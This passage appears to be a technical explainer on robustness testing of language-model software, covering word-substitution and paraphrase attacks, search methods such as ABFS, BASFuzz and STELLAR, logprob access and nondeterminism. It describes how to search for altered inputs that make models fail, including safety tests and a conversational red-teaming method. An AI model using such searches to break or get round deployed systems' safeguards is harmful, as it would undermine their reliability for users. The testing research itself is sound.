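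BASFuzz allows even more changes. In the paper's example, the prompt is "Please translate the following German sentence into English", and the filter leaves "translate" and "German" open to change. Besides synonyms, BASFuzz accepts broader and narrower terms, such as "transport" or "car" for "vehicle". WordNet lists Cockney as a kind of English, so unless the similarity ranking removes it, BASFuzz could generate a prompt for a translation into Cockney and lower the result's score for not matching standard English. Changing "vehicle" to "car" in the text to be translated causes a similar problem, because the reference translation still has "vehicle".

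Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that dictionary relations miss context, and they rank BASFuzz's candidate replacements with vectors from an LLM. According to their formula, though, the LLM receives the word and the candidate without the surrounding sentence, so the ranking can't use context either.

A tester can catch the worst altered prompts with little work by running each one on a set of unaltered examples. If accuracy collapses across the whole set, the prompt is the cause, and the tester can learn little about the individual examples from its failures.

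### Rewriting the text with an LLM

An LLM can change word order, length and tone at once. It might turn the headline into "With losses shrinking, the company's stock gained ground", which one-for-one replacement cannot produce. Because it works on the whole sentence, it is also unlikely to write "share damage". However, a rewrite may drop or add a fact unnoticed, and when the software fails, it is harder to tell which of the many changes caused the failure.

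The simplest design uses one rewrite per input. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), the model answers each multiple-choice question once in its original wording and once as a paraphrase. The result is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}_{\text{original}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Δ estimates how much an ordinary rewording lowers accuracy, whereas ABFS searches for the wording that does the most damage. But Δ can hide changes that cancel out. If 50 answers change from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right, Δ is zero even though 100 answers depended on the wording. Reporting both counts would show these changes.

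*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) applies paraphrasing on a much larger scale, to 53,966 benchmark questions. The LLM refused to paraphrase 31 of them (about 0.06%, not the "less than 0.0004%" printed in the paper), mostly because of explicit language or content that triggered its safety mechanisms. These refusals hardly matter for a general benchmark, but similar ones would matter a great deal when testing software that screens comments, because that software has to recognise the kinds of text an LLM refuses to rewrite.

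Asking an LLM for several paraphrases often produces near-copies. To avoid this, *From Natural Language to Executable Properties for Property-based Testing of Mobile Apps* (2026) uses Llama-3.1 to write a pool of candidates, then repeatedly selects the one that shares the fewest word sequences with the other texts. The software under test turns written descriptions of an app's behaviour into runnable checks, and it handled 956 of 1,180 paraphrased descriptions correctly, or 81%. The paper takes this as evidence of robustness, but the result supports that claim only if the software scored about the same on the original descriptions.

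A tester can also specify the kind of rewrite. *WebTestPilot* (2026) presents a tool that tests websites against written requirements, and its robustness experiment alters those requirements in four ways. An LLM adds typos and informal words, shortens the text to a draft with abbreviations, or rewrites it in another documentation style. The fourth removes 10% of the sentences at random. This can violate the paper's assumption that all essential information survives, because a removed sentence may state the expected result.

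Other methods combine rewriting with a search. Xu had an LLM write altered inputs to mislead itself, then filtered out any that lost the original meaning. On Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, these inputs changed far more answers than two existing collections of altered texts did. In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), one LLM rewrites a maths problem, another checks that the problem is still the same, and the model under test tries to solve it. The rewriting LLM then tries again, using the earlier versions and the checker's feedback. With N parallel attempts of up to K rounds each, a problem can go through N × K versions.

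The model passes only if it solves every version, so adding versions can make passing much less likely. If a model had a 98% chance of solving each version, independently of the others, it would pass a test with one version 98% of the time but a test with 20 versions only 67% of the time. Results from two such tests are comparable only if both tests allow the same number of versions.

When an LLM writes code, a tester can compare what the programs do. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that paraphrases a programming task, has the LLM write a program for each version and runs all the programs on the same random inputs. If their outputs differ, at least one program is wrong or a paraphrase has changed the task. The survey also covers CodeCocoon, which uses an LLM only to suggest synonyms. This makes word replacement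 somewhat sensitive to context while keeping the changes small enough to trace.

### Building inputs from templates and features

A tester can also generate new texts whose correct answers are known from the start, instead of altering existing ones. CheckList does this with templates, which are sentences with gaps and a list of words for each gap. According to *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a person needs about an hour to write five to seven templates. The paper presents a program that has an LLM write them instead, and reports average error detection rates of 30.9% for sentiment analysis and 34.6% for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

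Templates make it easy to target a particular weakness, such as negation, but the sentences can be stilted. One of Xing and colleagues' examples is "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight". To keep the language fluent, they tell the LLM to score its own templates and return only those with at least 9.5 out of 10. This check is weak because an LLM that writes awkward sentences may also rate them highly.

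STELLAR, which researchers from BMW and the Technical University of Munich presented in January 2026, replaces the template with a list of features, 13 for the in-car assistant. Some describe what the driver wants, such as the type of venue, the cuisine, the price and the rating. Others set the style, including politeness, slang and how indirect the request is. The rest add disturbances: missing words, fillers such as "hm", and words that sound like the intended ones, to imitate speech recognition errors.

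Each test case starts as a set of values, one for each feature, and there are 11,664,000 possible combinations. GPT-4o-mini then turns the chosen values into a request of at most 12 words. For example, it turned the values for an Italian bar, a rating of 4 and a polite tone into "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

The search starts with 20 random combinations. A genetic algorithm keeps those that led to the worst answers, swaps values between them and changes a few at random. Rules exclude combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop, and the program discards requests that are too similar to one another. Each run lasted three hours in the tests of the assistants and two hours in the safety study, which used eight features.

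*STELLAR* compares this with random combinations and with a method that systematically covers sets of four features. The safety study also includes ASTRAL, an earlier tool that works through feature combinations without learning from the results. On GPT-5-Chat, the most robust model, 27% of STELLAR's safety tests and 24% of its navigation tests failed, compared with 80% and 39% on the much smaller Mistral 7B. On average, STELLAR's tests failed 2.2 times as often as those of the best alternative in the safety study and about 2.5 times as often in the navigation study.

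The random method chose from the same features, so the improvement over it comes from the search. The comparison doesn't show that feature-based inputs find more failures than synonym replacement, because it included no word-replacement method.

STELLAR's advantage is also less clear for categories of failure than for the number of failures. In the safety study, random combinations covered more categories than STELLAR on four of the six models. On Mistral 7B, for example, they covered 92% of categories, compared with 82% for STELLAR. On GPT-5-Chat, STELLAR covered slightly more, 98% compared with 96%.

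The researchers made some effort to keep the requests realistic. They took the style features from real user interactions and discussions with BMW experts, and gave GPT-4o-mini ten sample requests for guidance. Two experts who had not worked on STELLAR then reviewed 50 generated requests and judged 93.5% of them valid on average. (Two yes-or-no verdicts on each of 50 requests can't average 93.5%, so they must have rated several aspects or used a finer scale.)

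This is better than no check, but it covers requests in general rather than the ones that caused failures. If 6.5% of all requests are invalid and all of them make the assistant fail, they would account for about a quarter of the navigation failures on GPT-5-Chat. The share could be higher because the search favours requests that make the assistant fail.

The researchers also grouped the failures of BMW's assistant into nine types and showed them to an expert with seven years of experience testing such systems. He considered all nine realistic but had not seen two of them before. In the first of these, an altered request led the assistant to search for "ae supermarket". In the second, the assistant gave the driver technical instructions about search filters. STELLAR found 83% of the recorded failures of the first type and 60% of the second. The 60% is only slightly more than expected, because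 a method that finds 2.5 times as many failures as each of its two rivals would account for 56% of the recorded failures of every type if its advantage were the same across types.

Some of the failures had little to do with language, such as a failed call to another part of the system. A synonym test on a bare model could never find these, which is a good reason to test the complete software. But without a seed input for comparison, a tester can't tell whether the wording caused a failure. The assistant might have failed to find a Thai café however politely or clearly the driver asked. A tester could check this by generating the same request without the slang and fillers. If the plain version works, the wording probably caused the failure.

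## How the search chooses alterations and where it gets stuck

Once a tester has decided which alterations to allow, the testing program still has to choose among them, and there are far too many to try. Suppose an input has 50 words that the program may replace and 25 candidates for each, which is the most that ABFS keeps. The number of versions with exactly m replaced words is

$$\binom{50}{m} \times 25^m$$

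This gives 1,250 one-word changes, 765,625 two-word changes and about 306 million three-word changes. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the total for any number of changes as $(T+1)^W - 1$, where W is the number of replaceable words and T is the number of candidates per word, which is about $10^{71}$ for this input.

A program could try every one-word change to a text. To search texts with more changes, it needs a rule for choosing which ones to try next, and with a poor rule it can miss a failure that is only two changes away from the original.

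### Which words to try first

Most of these programs start by ranking the words. TextFooler and ABFS delete each word in turn and measure how the software reacts. Write $c_y(I)$ for the software's confidence in label y on input I, and $I \setminus w$ for the input without the word w. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the word's importance is the drop in confidence:

$$\text{score}(w) = c_y(I) - c_y(I \setminus w)$$

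If the label changes from y to y′, the program adds the rise in confidence for the new label:

$$\text{score}(w) = \big[c_y(I) - c_y(I \setminus w)\big] + \big[c_{y'}(I \setminus w) - c_{y'}(I)\big]$$

If the software calls the earlier headline, "The company's share price rose as its losses declined", positive with a confidence of 0.90, and deleting "share" lowers this to 0.88, then "share" scores 0.02. Deleting "declined" might change the answer to negative, with a confidence of 0.40 for "positive" and 0.60 for "negative". Confidence in "positive" has then fallen by 0.50 and confidence in "negative" has risen by 0.50, from 0.10 to 0.60. This adds up to a score of 1.00 for "declined", so the program tries that word first.

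Deleting a word shows how much it matters, but not whether any permitted replacement will have an effect. A company's name, for example, could score highly but have no synonyms. PWWS accounts for both. As Yoo and colleagues describe it, the program replaces each word with a placeholder for an unknown word, records the change in confidence, and multiplies that change by the largest gain from any of the word's synonyms. A word without useful synonyms drops to the bottom of the list, but the program has to try every synonym of every word before the search can start.

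The benefit of ranking words varies a great deal. Yoo and colleagues included a control that took the words in random order. On Yelp reviews, with BERT as the model and WordNet as the source of synonyms, the deletion ranking had a success rate of 54.3% and the random order 53.9%. With candidates from HowNet, another lexical database, the rates were 91.9% and 72.3%. Order can matter even without a limit on queries, because the constraints restrict how far the whole text may differ from the original, and changing unimportant words first uses up part of that allowance with little effect on the model's output.

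A ranking can also become outdated as the program changes words. In an invented headline such as "Profits rose and sales increased", the software can recognise good news from either verb, so deleting one hardly lowers its confidence, and both get low scores. Once the program has replaced "rose" with something weaker, the label depends mainly on "increased", but the original ranking still has that word near the bottom.

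BASFuzz ranks the words once, on the seed input. ABFS makes a new ranking for every text it develops further, which costs one query per word each time. It then adjusts each score using the word's history:

$$S_i' = S_i + \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \Delta S_{ij}$$

$S_i$ is the word's current score, and the $\Delta S_{ij}$ are up to five of the most recent drops in confidence recorded for that word. Xiao and colleagues set every weight α to 1, so the adjustment is a plain average. They call this adjustment the adaptive part of the method and argue that it evens out unreliable single measurements.

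Averaging also makes the ranking slower to react. Suppose "increased" scored 0.02 at first and scores 0.30 now, after the change to "rose". Its adjusted score is 0.30 plus the average of 0.02 and 0.30, or 0.46. A word that scored 0.25 both times now matters less than "increased", but it ranks higher because its adjusted score is 0.50. The adjustment therefore partly undoes the benefit of ranking the words again.

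### Four ways to search

The simplest search method is greedy search:

1. Start with the seed input as the current text.
2. Make every permitted one-word change to the current text and query the software with each result.
3. If one of the results changes the label, report it and stop.
4. Otherwise, make the result with the lowest confidence the new current text and return to step 2. If no result lowers the confidence, stop without a failure.

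TextFooler and PWWS use a version of the search that takes less computation. They go through the words in ranked order, keep the most damaging replacement for each word, and never go back to a word they have already replaced.

Greedy search can get stuck because it commits to the best change at each step. Suppose a sentiment classifier with two labels gives the correct one a confidence of 0.90. Change A lowers this to 0.75, and change B lowers it only to 0.82, so greedy search takes A. The best follow-up lowers the confidence to 0.71, no further change lowers it, and the search ends without finding a failure. If the search had taken B, a follow-up change would have lowered the confidence to 0.48 and flipped the label. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar case, in which greedy search stalls at 0.714 while best-first search reaches 0.497.

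This can only happen if changes reinforce each other. On the seed input, C can't have lowered the confidence below 0.75, or greedy search would have taken it instead of A. So C lowers the confidence by at most 0.15 on its own but by 0.34 after B. If each change usually helped less the more changes the program had already made, a property called submodularity, greedy search would usually come close to the best possible result. Yoo and colleagues suspect that submodularity roughly holds for transformers, the type of model that includes both BERT and today's LLMs. If they are right, dead ends like this one are fairly rare.

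Beam search reduces the risk by keeping the best b texts at each step instead of only one. With b = 2, the program keeps both A and B, finds follow-ups at 0.71 and 0.48, and reports the failure. But if another change D had given 0.78, the beam would have kept A and D and dropped B permanently. A wider beam would have kept B but required more queries at every step.

Best-first search keeps a queue of all the texts it has tried but not yet altered further, ordered by confidence. It always continues from the text with the lowest confidence, wherever that text came from. In the example, it follows A to 0.71, gets no lower, and eventually returns to B. Every altered version of A that scores below 0.82 comes before B in the queue, though, and there are 1,225 ways to change a second word in an input like the one above, so the program may run out of queries before it reaches B.

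Simulated annealing follows a single text, like greedy search, but sometimes accepts a change for the worse. If a change raises the confidence by Δ, the program accepts it with probability

$$p = e^{-\Delta / T}$$

T is a "temperature" that starts high and falls as the search goes on. Suppose the search has reached 0.71 and the next possible step is back to A at 0.75. The probability of accepting this step is 67% at a temperature of 0.1, but about 2% at 0.01. The program therefore explores widely at first and becomes nearly greedy later. It may leave a dead end early on, but it has no queue that stores B for later.

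### What ABFS keeps in its queue

In the algorithm that Xiao and colleagues published, ABFS queues a new text only if its confidence is lower than the current best. Whether it queues B therefore depends on which text it tries first. If it tries B first, B's 0.82 is lower than the original 0.90, so B joins the queue, followed by A. If it tries A first, the best is already 0.75, so it discards B and gets stuck just as greedy search does.

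Synonyms for the same word are an exception, because the program updates the current best only after it has tried all of them. If A and B are two such synonyms, it compares both with 0.90 and queues both, whatever their order. So ABFS can recover from choosing the wrong synonym, but it can recover from choosing the wrong word only if it tried the better word first. The ranking makes that order less likely, because it puts the words with the largest immediate effect at the front.

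Xiao and colleagues claim more for the queue than this, writing that it achieves "global optimization". They trace best-first search to a 1968 algorithm by Hart and colleagues for finding the shortest path, which guarantees an optimal solution if its estimates satisfy

$$H(n) \le c(n, m) + H(m)$$

H estimates the remaining distance to the goal, and c is the actual length of the step from n to m. ABFS uses the software's confidence as H, but a confidence of 0.71 doesn't estimate how many more words have to change. The published algorithm also doesn't count the changes made so far when it orders the queue. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to ABFS.

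ABFS tries every permitted one-word change to the seed input before any two-word change, which may matter more than its queue. For each text it develops, it applies each word's replacements separately to that text, whereas TextFooler and PWWS keep each replacement and add the next one to it. If changing only the eighth word in the ranking would flip the label, ABFS finds that one-word change, while TextFooler and PWWS reach the word with up to seven others already replaced.

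This could explain why ABFS alters only about one word per input on average. In a test case with one altered word, ABFS never had to return to an earlier text, so the queue can't have been the reason it succeeded.

### Replacing one part at a time

Xiao and colleagues tested the components of ABFS on Llama-2-13B with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component at a time. The table gives the success rates in percent.

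| Search | Financial Phrasebank | AG's News | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 84.7 | 46.0 | 89.1 |
| Greedy with adaptive ranking | 82.3 | 51.1 | 93.0 |
| Best-first | 94.1 | 68.6 | 97.0 |
| Best-first with adaptive ranking (ABFS) | 95.7 | 70.8 | 98.1 |

Replacing greedy search with best-first search raised the success rate by 8 to 23 percentage points. Adaptive ranking then added only 1 to 2 points, and some of that gain could be due to chance.

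The greedy row's success rates, change rates and perplexities are identical to those of PWWS on the same model, to the third decimal. The "standard greedy search" is therefore almost certainly PWWS itself, which has its own way of ranking words. The constraints may also differ, because Xiao and colleagues say they ran the older methods with the settings from the original papers, so part of the gain may come from these differences and not from the search.

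The change rates support the same conclusion. On AG's News, the greedy version altered 12.9% of the words and the adaptive greedy version only 1.0%. Changing the order in which the search tries words is unlikely to make that much difference by itself. Either the two versions had different limits, or the 12.9% is a misprint, since PWWS altered 1% to 6% of the words in all the other settings.

Comparing the two adaptive versions is safer, since they presumably differ only in the search. On Llama-2-13B, best-first search adds 13 points over greedy search on Financial Phrasebank, 20 on AG's News and 5 on MR, which is decent evidence that it found failures greedy search missed. The result may not hold for other models, since PWWS slightly outdid ABFS on two of the three data sets with Llama-2-70B.

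### Comparisons on equal terms

Yoo and colleagues had warned about such comparisons in 2020. Researchers who proposed a new search method often also changed the permitted replacements or the constraints, so nobody could tell which change had raised the success rate. Yoo and colleagues therefore ran each search method on the same sets of permitted texts. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on Yelp reviews, MR film reviews, and the sentence pairs in SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

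The table gives some of their success rates, in percent, for BERT with WordNet synonyms and no limit on queries. Particle swarm optimization develops 60 altered texts at once and steers them towards the best found so far.

| Search | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy, random order | 53.9 | 53.4 | 46.2 |
| Ranked greedy, by deletion | 54.3 | 54.0 | 46.7 |
| Ranked greedy, PWWS order | 58.2 | 58.2 | 49.1 |
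| Greedy | 63.2 | 59.4 | 49.6 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3 | 65.8 | 52.6 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9 | 65.4 | 51.9 |

Greedy search, which tries every word at each step, does better than all the ranked versions, and a beam of eight adds another 3 to 6 points. Yoo and colleagues found that PWWS was on average 2.5% behind greedy search across all their experiments, and they question whether it is worth using. Ordinary greedy search may therefore share some of ABFS's advantage over PWWS.

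The share of words altered supports this. On Yelp texts that every method broke, the ranked search by deletion altered 9.4% of the words, while greedy search altered only 4.8%. Greedy search compares the changes to all words before choosing one, as ABFS does in its first pass, and it needs no queue to do so.

The set of permitted texts mattered far more than the search method. On the film reviews, greedy search had a success rate of 20.6% with replacements from word vectors under strict similarity limits, 59.4% with WordNet and 78.6% with HowNet. Switching from greedy search to a beam of eight added at most 6.4 percentage points on those reviews.

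Which method performs best also depends on how many queries each one may use. Yoo and colleagues compared success rates at the same number of queries, up to 20,000 per text for Yelp and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On the Yelp and film reviews, the ranked methods found failures sooner, but greedy and beam search overtook them with larger budgets. The models tested were much smaller than LLMs, so the size of the differences may not carry over. The experimental design still applies to LLMs, and the same controls would have made the ablation of ABFS more convincing.

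### Beams that change their width

Adaptive beam search, which Xiao and colleagues present in the AORTA paper, can change the beam width (the number of texts it keeps) during the search. It can also backtrack to an earlier text. These features address the two weaknesses of the ordinary beam in the example above, which was too narrow to keep B and could not return to it.

In the BASFuzz paper, Xiao and colleagues later compared adaptive beam search with ABFS on newer models, in 15 translation and 15 classification settings. Adaptive beam search had the higher success rate in 26 of the 30. The average gap was about 4 points in translation and 2 in classification. However, adaptive beam search altered more words than ABFS in all but one of the settings. It isn't clear whether it searched better or just kept making changes after ABFS had stopped.

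Greedy search methods had very different success rates in the same comparison. GreedyFuzz, a greedy program that Xiao and colleagues wrote for it, had an average success rate of 33% in classification, while PWWS and TextFooler, also greedy, had 66% and 68%. All three commit to one change at a time, so the difference must come from the ranking, the replacements or other details. Beating GreedyFuzz therefore doesn't prove that greedy search is the problem.

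### Annealing in BASFuzz

BASFuzz combines beam search with simulated annealing. It goes through the words in the order of its initial ranking. In each round, it tries up to ten replacements for the next word in every text in the beam and uses the annealing rule to determine which results are eligible for the next beam. It then sets a new beam width and fills the beam from those results by a weighted random draw. For translation, the search uses low BLEU scores instead of low confidence, and it succeeds when the score falls below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

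Xiao and colleagues intend the annealing rule to help the search escape dead ends early on and to be stricter later. But the published formula compares each new text with the seed input, not with the text it came from. Suppose the seed input has a BLEU score of 0.40, the search has reached 0.25, and the next change would raise the score to 0.35. Ordinary annealing would treat this as a worse result and accept it less often as the temperature fell. BASFuzz always accepts it, because 0.35 is still below 0.40.

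The temperature has little effect on the other texts either. It starts at 1 and follows

$$T(t) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3 \ln(1 + t)}$$

where t is the number of rounds. After 50 rounds it is still 0.46. A text that scores 0.05 above the seed input, and is therefore worse for the test than no change at all, would still have a 90% chance of acceptance. The rule lets nearly everything through from start to finish.

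The random draw isn't very selective either. If its weights follow the exponential formula that Xiao and colleagues give for a related step, a text with a BLEU score of 0.25 is only about 10% more likely to enter the beam than one with a score of 0.35. The search probably keeps moving toward better texts because of a step they call elitism, which carries the best text so far into the next round with a probability of at least 90%.

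The program sets the beam width by entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread over its parts. It divides each text's BLEU score by the sum of the scores to get shares $p_i$, and calculates

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The new width is then

$$b_{t+1} = \max\big(2,\ \min(6,\ b_t(1 + H/6),\ b_t + 1)\big)$$

The formula widens the beam faster when the texts' scores are the same, which is almost the opposite of what Xiao and colleagues intend. They want a wide beam when the texts differ a lot and a narrow one when they have become alike. Two texts that both score 0.40 have equal shares and an entropy (H) of 0.69, the maximum for two texts. If they score 0.70 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.38. The beam also never shrinks under this rule, because H can't be negative. Only the elitism step makes it smaller, by taking one place off the draw for the text it carries over.

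The method did well in its ablation, though the published code may differ from these formulas. Xiao and colleagues ran four versions on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The columns are translations into English, and success rates are percentages.

| Search | Czech | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard beam search | 54.7 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| With the entropy rule | 56.7 | 65.7 | 63.3 |
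| With annealing | 57.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 |
| With both (BASFuzz) | 64.6 | 72.7 | 69.9 |

Together, the two additions raised the success rate by 8 to 10 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. The full version also altered fewer words than any other version, so larger changes don't explain the gain.

The ablation shows that the combination works on this model, but not why. If the rules behave as the formulas suggest, the gain could come from more variety in the beam rather than from the temperature or the entropy. Two more versions would help settle this. One would use a fixed beam of six texts, to show whether a wider beam is enough. The other would accept texts at random at the same overall rate as the annealing rule.

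*Value Probes* (2026) uses a control of this kind for a related problem. It applies beam search to red teaming, in which a tester tries to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, here over a whole conversation. An LLM acting as auditor proposes several next messages for each conversation in the beam, and the model under test answers each one. The program then uses a ranking method to choose which conversations to continue. In the control version, it chooses them at random.

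Comparing the ranked versions with the random one isolates the effect of the ranking. The paper measures the effect of the beam itself by comparing the random version with Petri, an existing auditing tool that follows one line of conversation at a time and lets the auditor decide whether to go back. Petri receives the same token budget, so the beam can't do better simply by sending more messages.

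A tester could do the same with ABFS by keeping the queue but picking the next text from it at random. If the success rate hardly fell, the software's confidence scores would not be guiding the search.

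## What the tester can observe and what each query costs

A search can use only what the software returns. A tester who runs an open model on their own machine can read the probability of every token, while a finished product may return only a label or a paragraph of text.

### From probabilities to free text

The most detailed signal is the model's own probability for the label. An LLM assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so if the answer is the single token "positive", the probability of that token is the confidence in the label. For a label y made of several tokens, the tester multiplies their probabilities:

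$$p(y \mid I) = \prod_i p(t_i \mid I, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Interfaces usually return these probabilities as logarithms, known as logprobs. They reveal even a fall from 0.93 to 0.91, so the search can identify which of two synonyms lowers the probability more. Logprobs are less useful for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. That reasoning has often determined the label before the model outputs it, so the label's probability may be close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

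When the tester can observe only the label, nearly every word usually gets an importance score of zero, because deleting it doesn't change the label. In the earlier example, with 50 replaceable words and 25 candidates for each, suppose that no single change flips the label but exactly one of the 765,625 two-word changes does. Finding that change takes about 383,000 queries on average with labels alone, but at most 2,475 with confidence scores, provided that the single change that lowers confidence most is half of the pair. Label-only testing works much better when many different changes cause a failure, because a random choice soon hits one of them.

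If the software's answers vary from run to run, the tester can estimate the missing probability by repeating each query and counting the labels. This is expensive. To tell a probability of 0.90 from one of 0.85 with a gap of two standard errors, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{4\,(0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{0.05^2} \approx 350$$

runs of each text.

A cheaper substitute is to ask the model how confident it is. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) used this stated confidence to guide word substitutions without access to the model's internals. As the program replaced words, the stated confidence fell until the answer changed. The paper also notes that giving users a confidence score may make a model easier to attack.

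Using the model's stated confidence to guide the search has two drawbacks. A model that answers in round numbers may report 95% for two slightly different texts, which gives the tester no more guidance than the label alone. And if the product's prompt doesn't include a request for a score, the tester has to add one, and is then testing a slightly different program from the one customers use.

For free text, the search can follow a score such as BLEU, as Xiao and colleagues do for translation in BASFuzz:

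$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (P_1 P_2 P_3 P_4)^{1/4}$$

Pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference translation, and BP lowers the score of outputs that are too short. If the shares for one- to four-word sequences are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and there is no length penalty, the score is 0.44. If an alteration removes the last shared four-word sequence, the score drops to zero unless the program smooths it. The score can therefore change abruptly, and it tracks wording more closely than meaning. It also requires a reference text, which a tester rarely has for an open-ended conversation.

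### What commercial interfaces return

OpenAI has withdrawn logprobs from its strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token.

Whether the smaller models return logprobs is less clear. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support logprobs, but still gets some from GPT-5.1. Another developer, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them from GPT-5.1 by switching its reasoning off. OpenAI's *model guidance* says that users can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If logprobs are still unavailable during reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna may return them with reasoning off, and GPT-6.1 Sol won't return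 them. A tester can check with a single request.

Even a model that supports logprobs may not return them for the software under test. *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes a developer who received an empty list of logprobs once the request forced the answer into a fixed format, though GPT-4.1 returned them with the same setting. Classification software often uses a fixed format to ensure it gets only a label.

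According to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in the forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Google's Gemini didn't yet support logprobs through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The question was about Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is long out of date, and the reply didn't cover Google's own interface.

Losing access to logprobs affects ordinary developers as well as testers. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used logprobs as a confidence score lost them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini and asked what to use instead. Testers of software built on GPT-6 Astra have to rely on labels, the model's stated confidence or the text itself. Methods that need the model's own probabilities now work mainly on open models.

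### When the same input gives different answers

LLM-based software can answer the same input differently on two occasions, so a search can wrongly attribute a changed answer to the alteration. Answers often vary even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in LLMs, quotes Anthropic's documentation as warning that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at this setting. It attributes this to batching, in which a provider processes many users' requests together and the make-up of the batch slightly affects the calculation. It also describes an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, in which a large open model gave 80 different completions in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. All 1,000 completions were identical when the model ran with software that removed the effect of batching.

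Outputs can differ in wording and still get the same verdict. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 versions of the code per experiment at temperature zero. The versions differed in things like variable names and comments, but all of them were correct.

The verdict is most likely to change when the model assigns similar probabilities to competing answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation in token probabilities was negligible near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also reports that the variation left at temperature zero is limited to the few items where the model's top two options are nearly tied. It reports that accuracy can shift by a few points between runs, most of all for reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of thought.

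This complicates robustness testing because the search is designed to make the software less certain of its answer. In the ABFS illustration, the search ends at a confidence of 0.497. With two labels, that is nearly an even split, so a second run on the same text might well give the original answer.

The search also gets many chances to be lucky. Suppose the software gives a wrong answer by chance with probability q on each query, and the alterations have no effect at all. If the program stops at the first wrong answer, the chance that it reports a failure within n queries is

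$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

Over 400 queries, the chance of at least one lucky flip is 87% if q is 0.5% and 33% if q is 0.1%. Xiao and colleagues ran each ABFS experiment three times and each BASFuzz experiment six times, but averaging doesn't remove this error, because lucky flips raise the success rate in every run.

The remedy is to repeat the unaltered input as well. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) did this at temperature zero and measured how many outputs were distinct.

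| Model | Same input repeated | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The alterations clearly had an effect, but without the middle column a tester would have attributed all the variation to them. Both models are old, and the figures count differences in text, not wrong answers. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text whether or not the input was altered.

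As a control for a classifier, the tester could run the altered input another 20 times and the unaltered input 20 times after the search reports a failure. If the software is wrong 18 times on the altered text and once on the original, the alteration almost certainly caused the errors. If it is wrong three times on the altered text and twice on the original, there is no good evidence that the alteration had any effect. The 20 runs of the altered input must exclude the answer that ended the search, because the search program selected it for being wrong. The check adds 40 queries to a search that has already used several hundred.

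Setting the temperature to zero makes the test more repeatable but can change what it measures. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 and the software runs at a temperature of 1, users get another answer 40% of the time, but a test at temperature zero would almost always show "positive". *GYROval* cites a true/false example by Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 shifted the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. When the software runs at a temperature above zero, it makes more sense to test whether an alteration raises the rate of wrong answers than whether it produces a single wrong answer.

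### Queries, days and dollars

Xiao and colleagues report how many queries and seconds ABFS needed per successful test case on Llama-2-13B. The last column multiplies the seconds by 1,000 to give the total time for 1,000 inputs run one after another.

| Data set | Queries | Seconds | Days for 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Phrasebank | 365 | 728 | 8.4 |
| AG's News | 435 | 1,409 | 16.3 |
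| MR | 442 | 554 | 6.4 |

Inputs have roughly 100 words, so the initial ranking takes about 100 of these queries. On the financial texts, that leaves about 265 for trying synonyms, far fewer than the number of possible one-word changes to a typical input. The average search therefore ends before ABFS has developed a second text, which is more evidence that its queue seldom matters.

The number of queries "per successful test case" must be an average per input, over either all tested inputs or only the successful ones, not the total queries divided by the number of successes. With random word edits on the film reviews, ABFS succeeded on 1.5% of inputs and reportedly used 74 queries per success. Dividing the total by the successes would imply about one query per input, but ranking the words takes many more than that. If the average covers all tested inputs, random edits need about 4,850 queries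 for each failure found, compared with about 450 for synonyms, even though Xiao and colleagues call the random version the fastest.

Running time depends on more than the number of queries, so the fastest method may not be the one that uses the fewest queries. On the film reviews, ABFS used only 4% fewer queries than the greedy version but took 37% less time. In the BASFuzz experiments on Czech texts, choosing replacements with GloVe took 224 seconds and 210 queries per success. The full method used only 149 queries but took 284 seconds, because it spent extra time comparing words with an LLM. A developer who pays for each query would prefer the full method.

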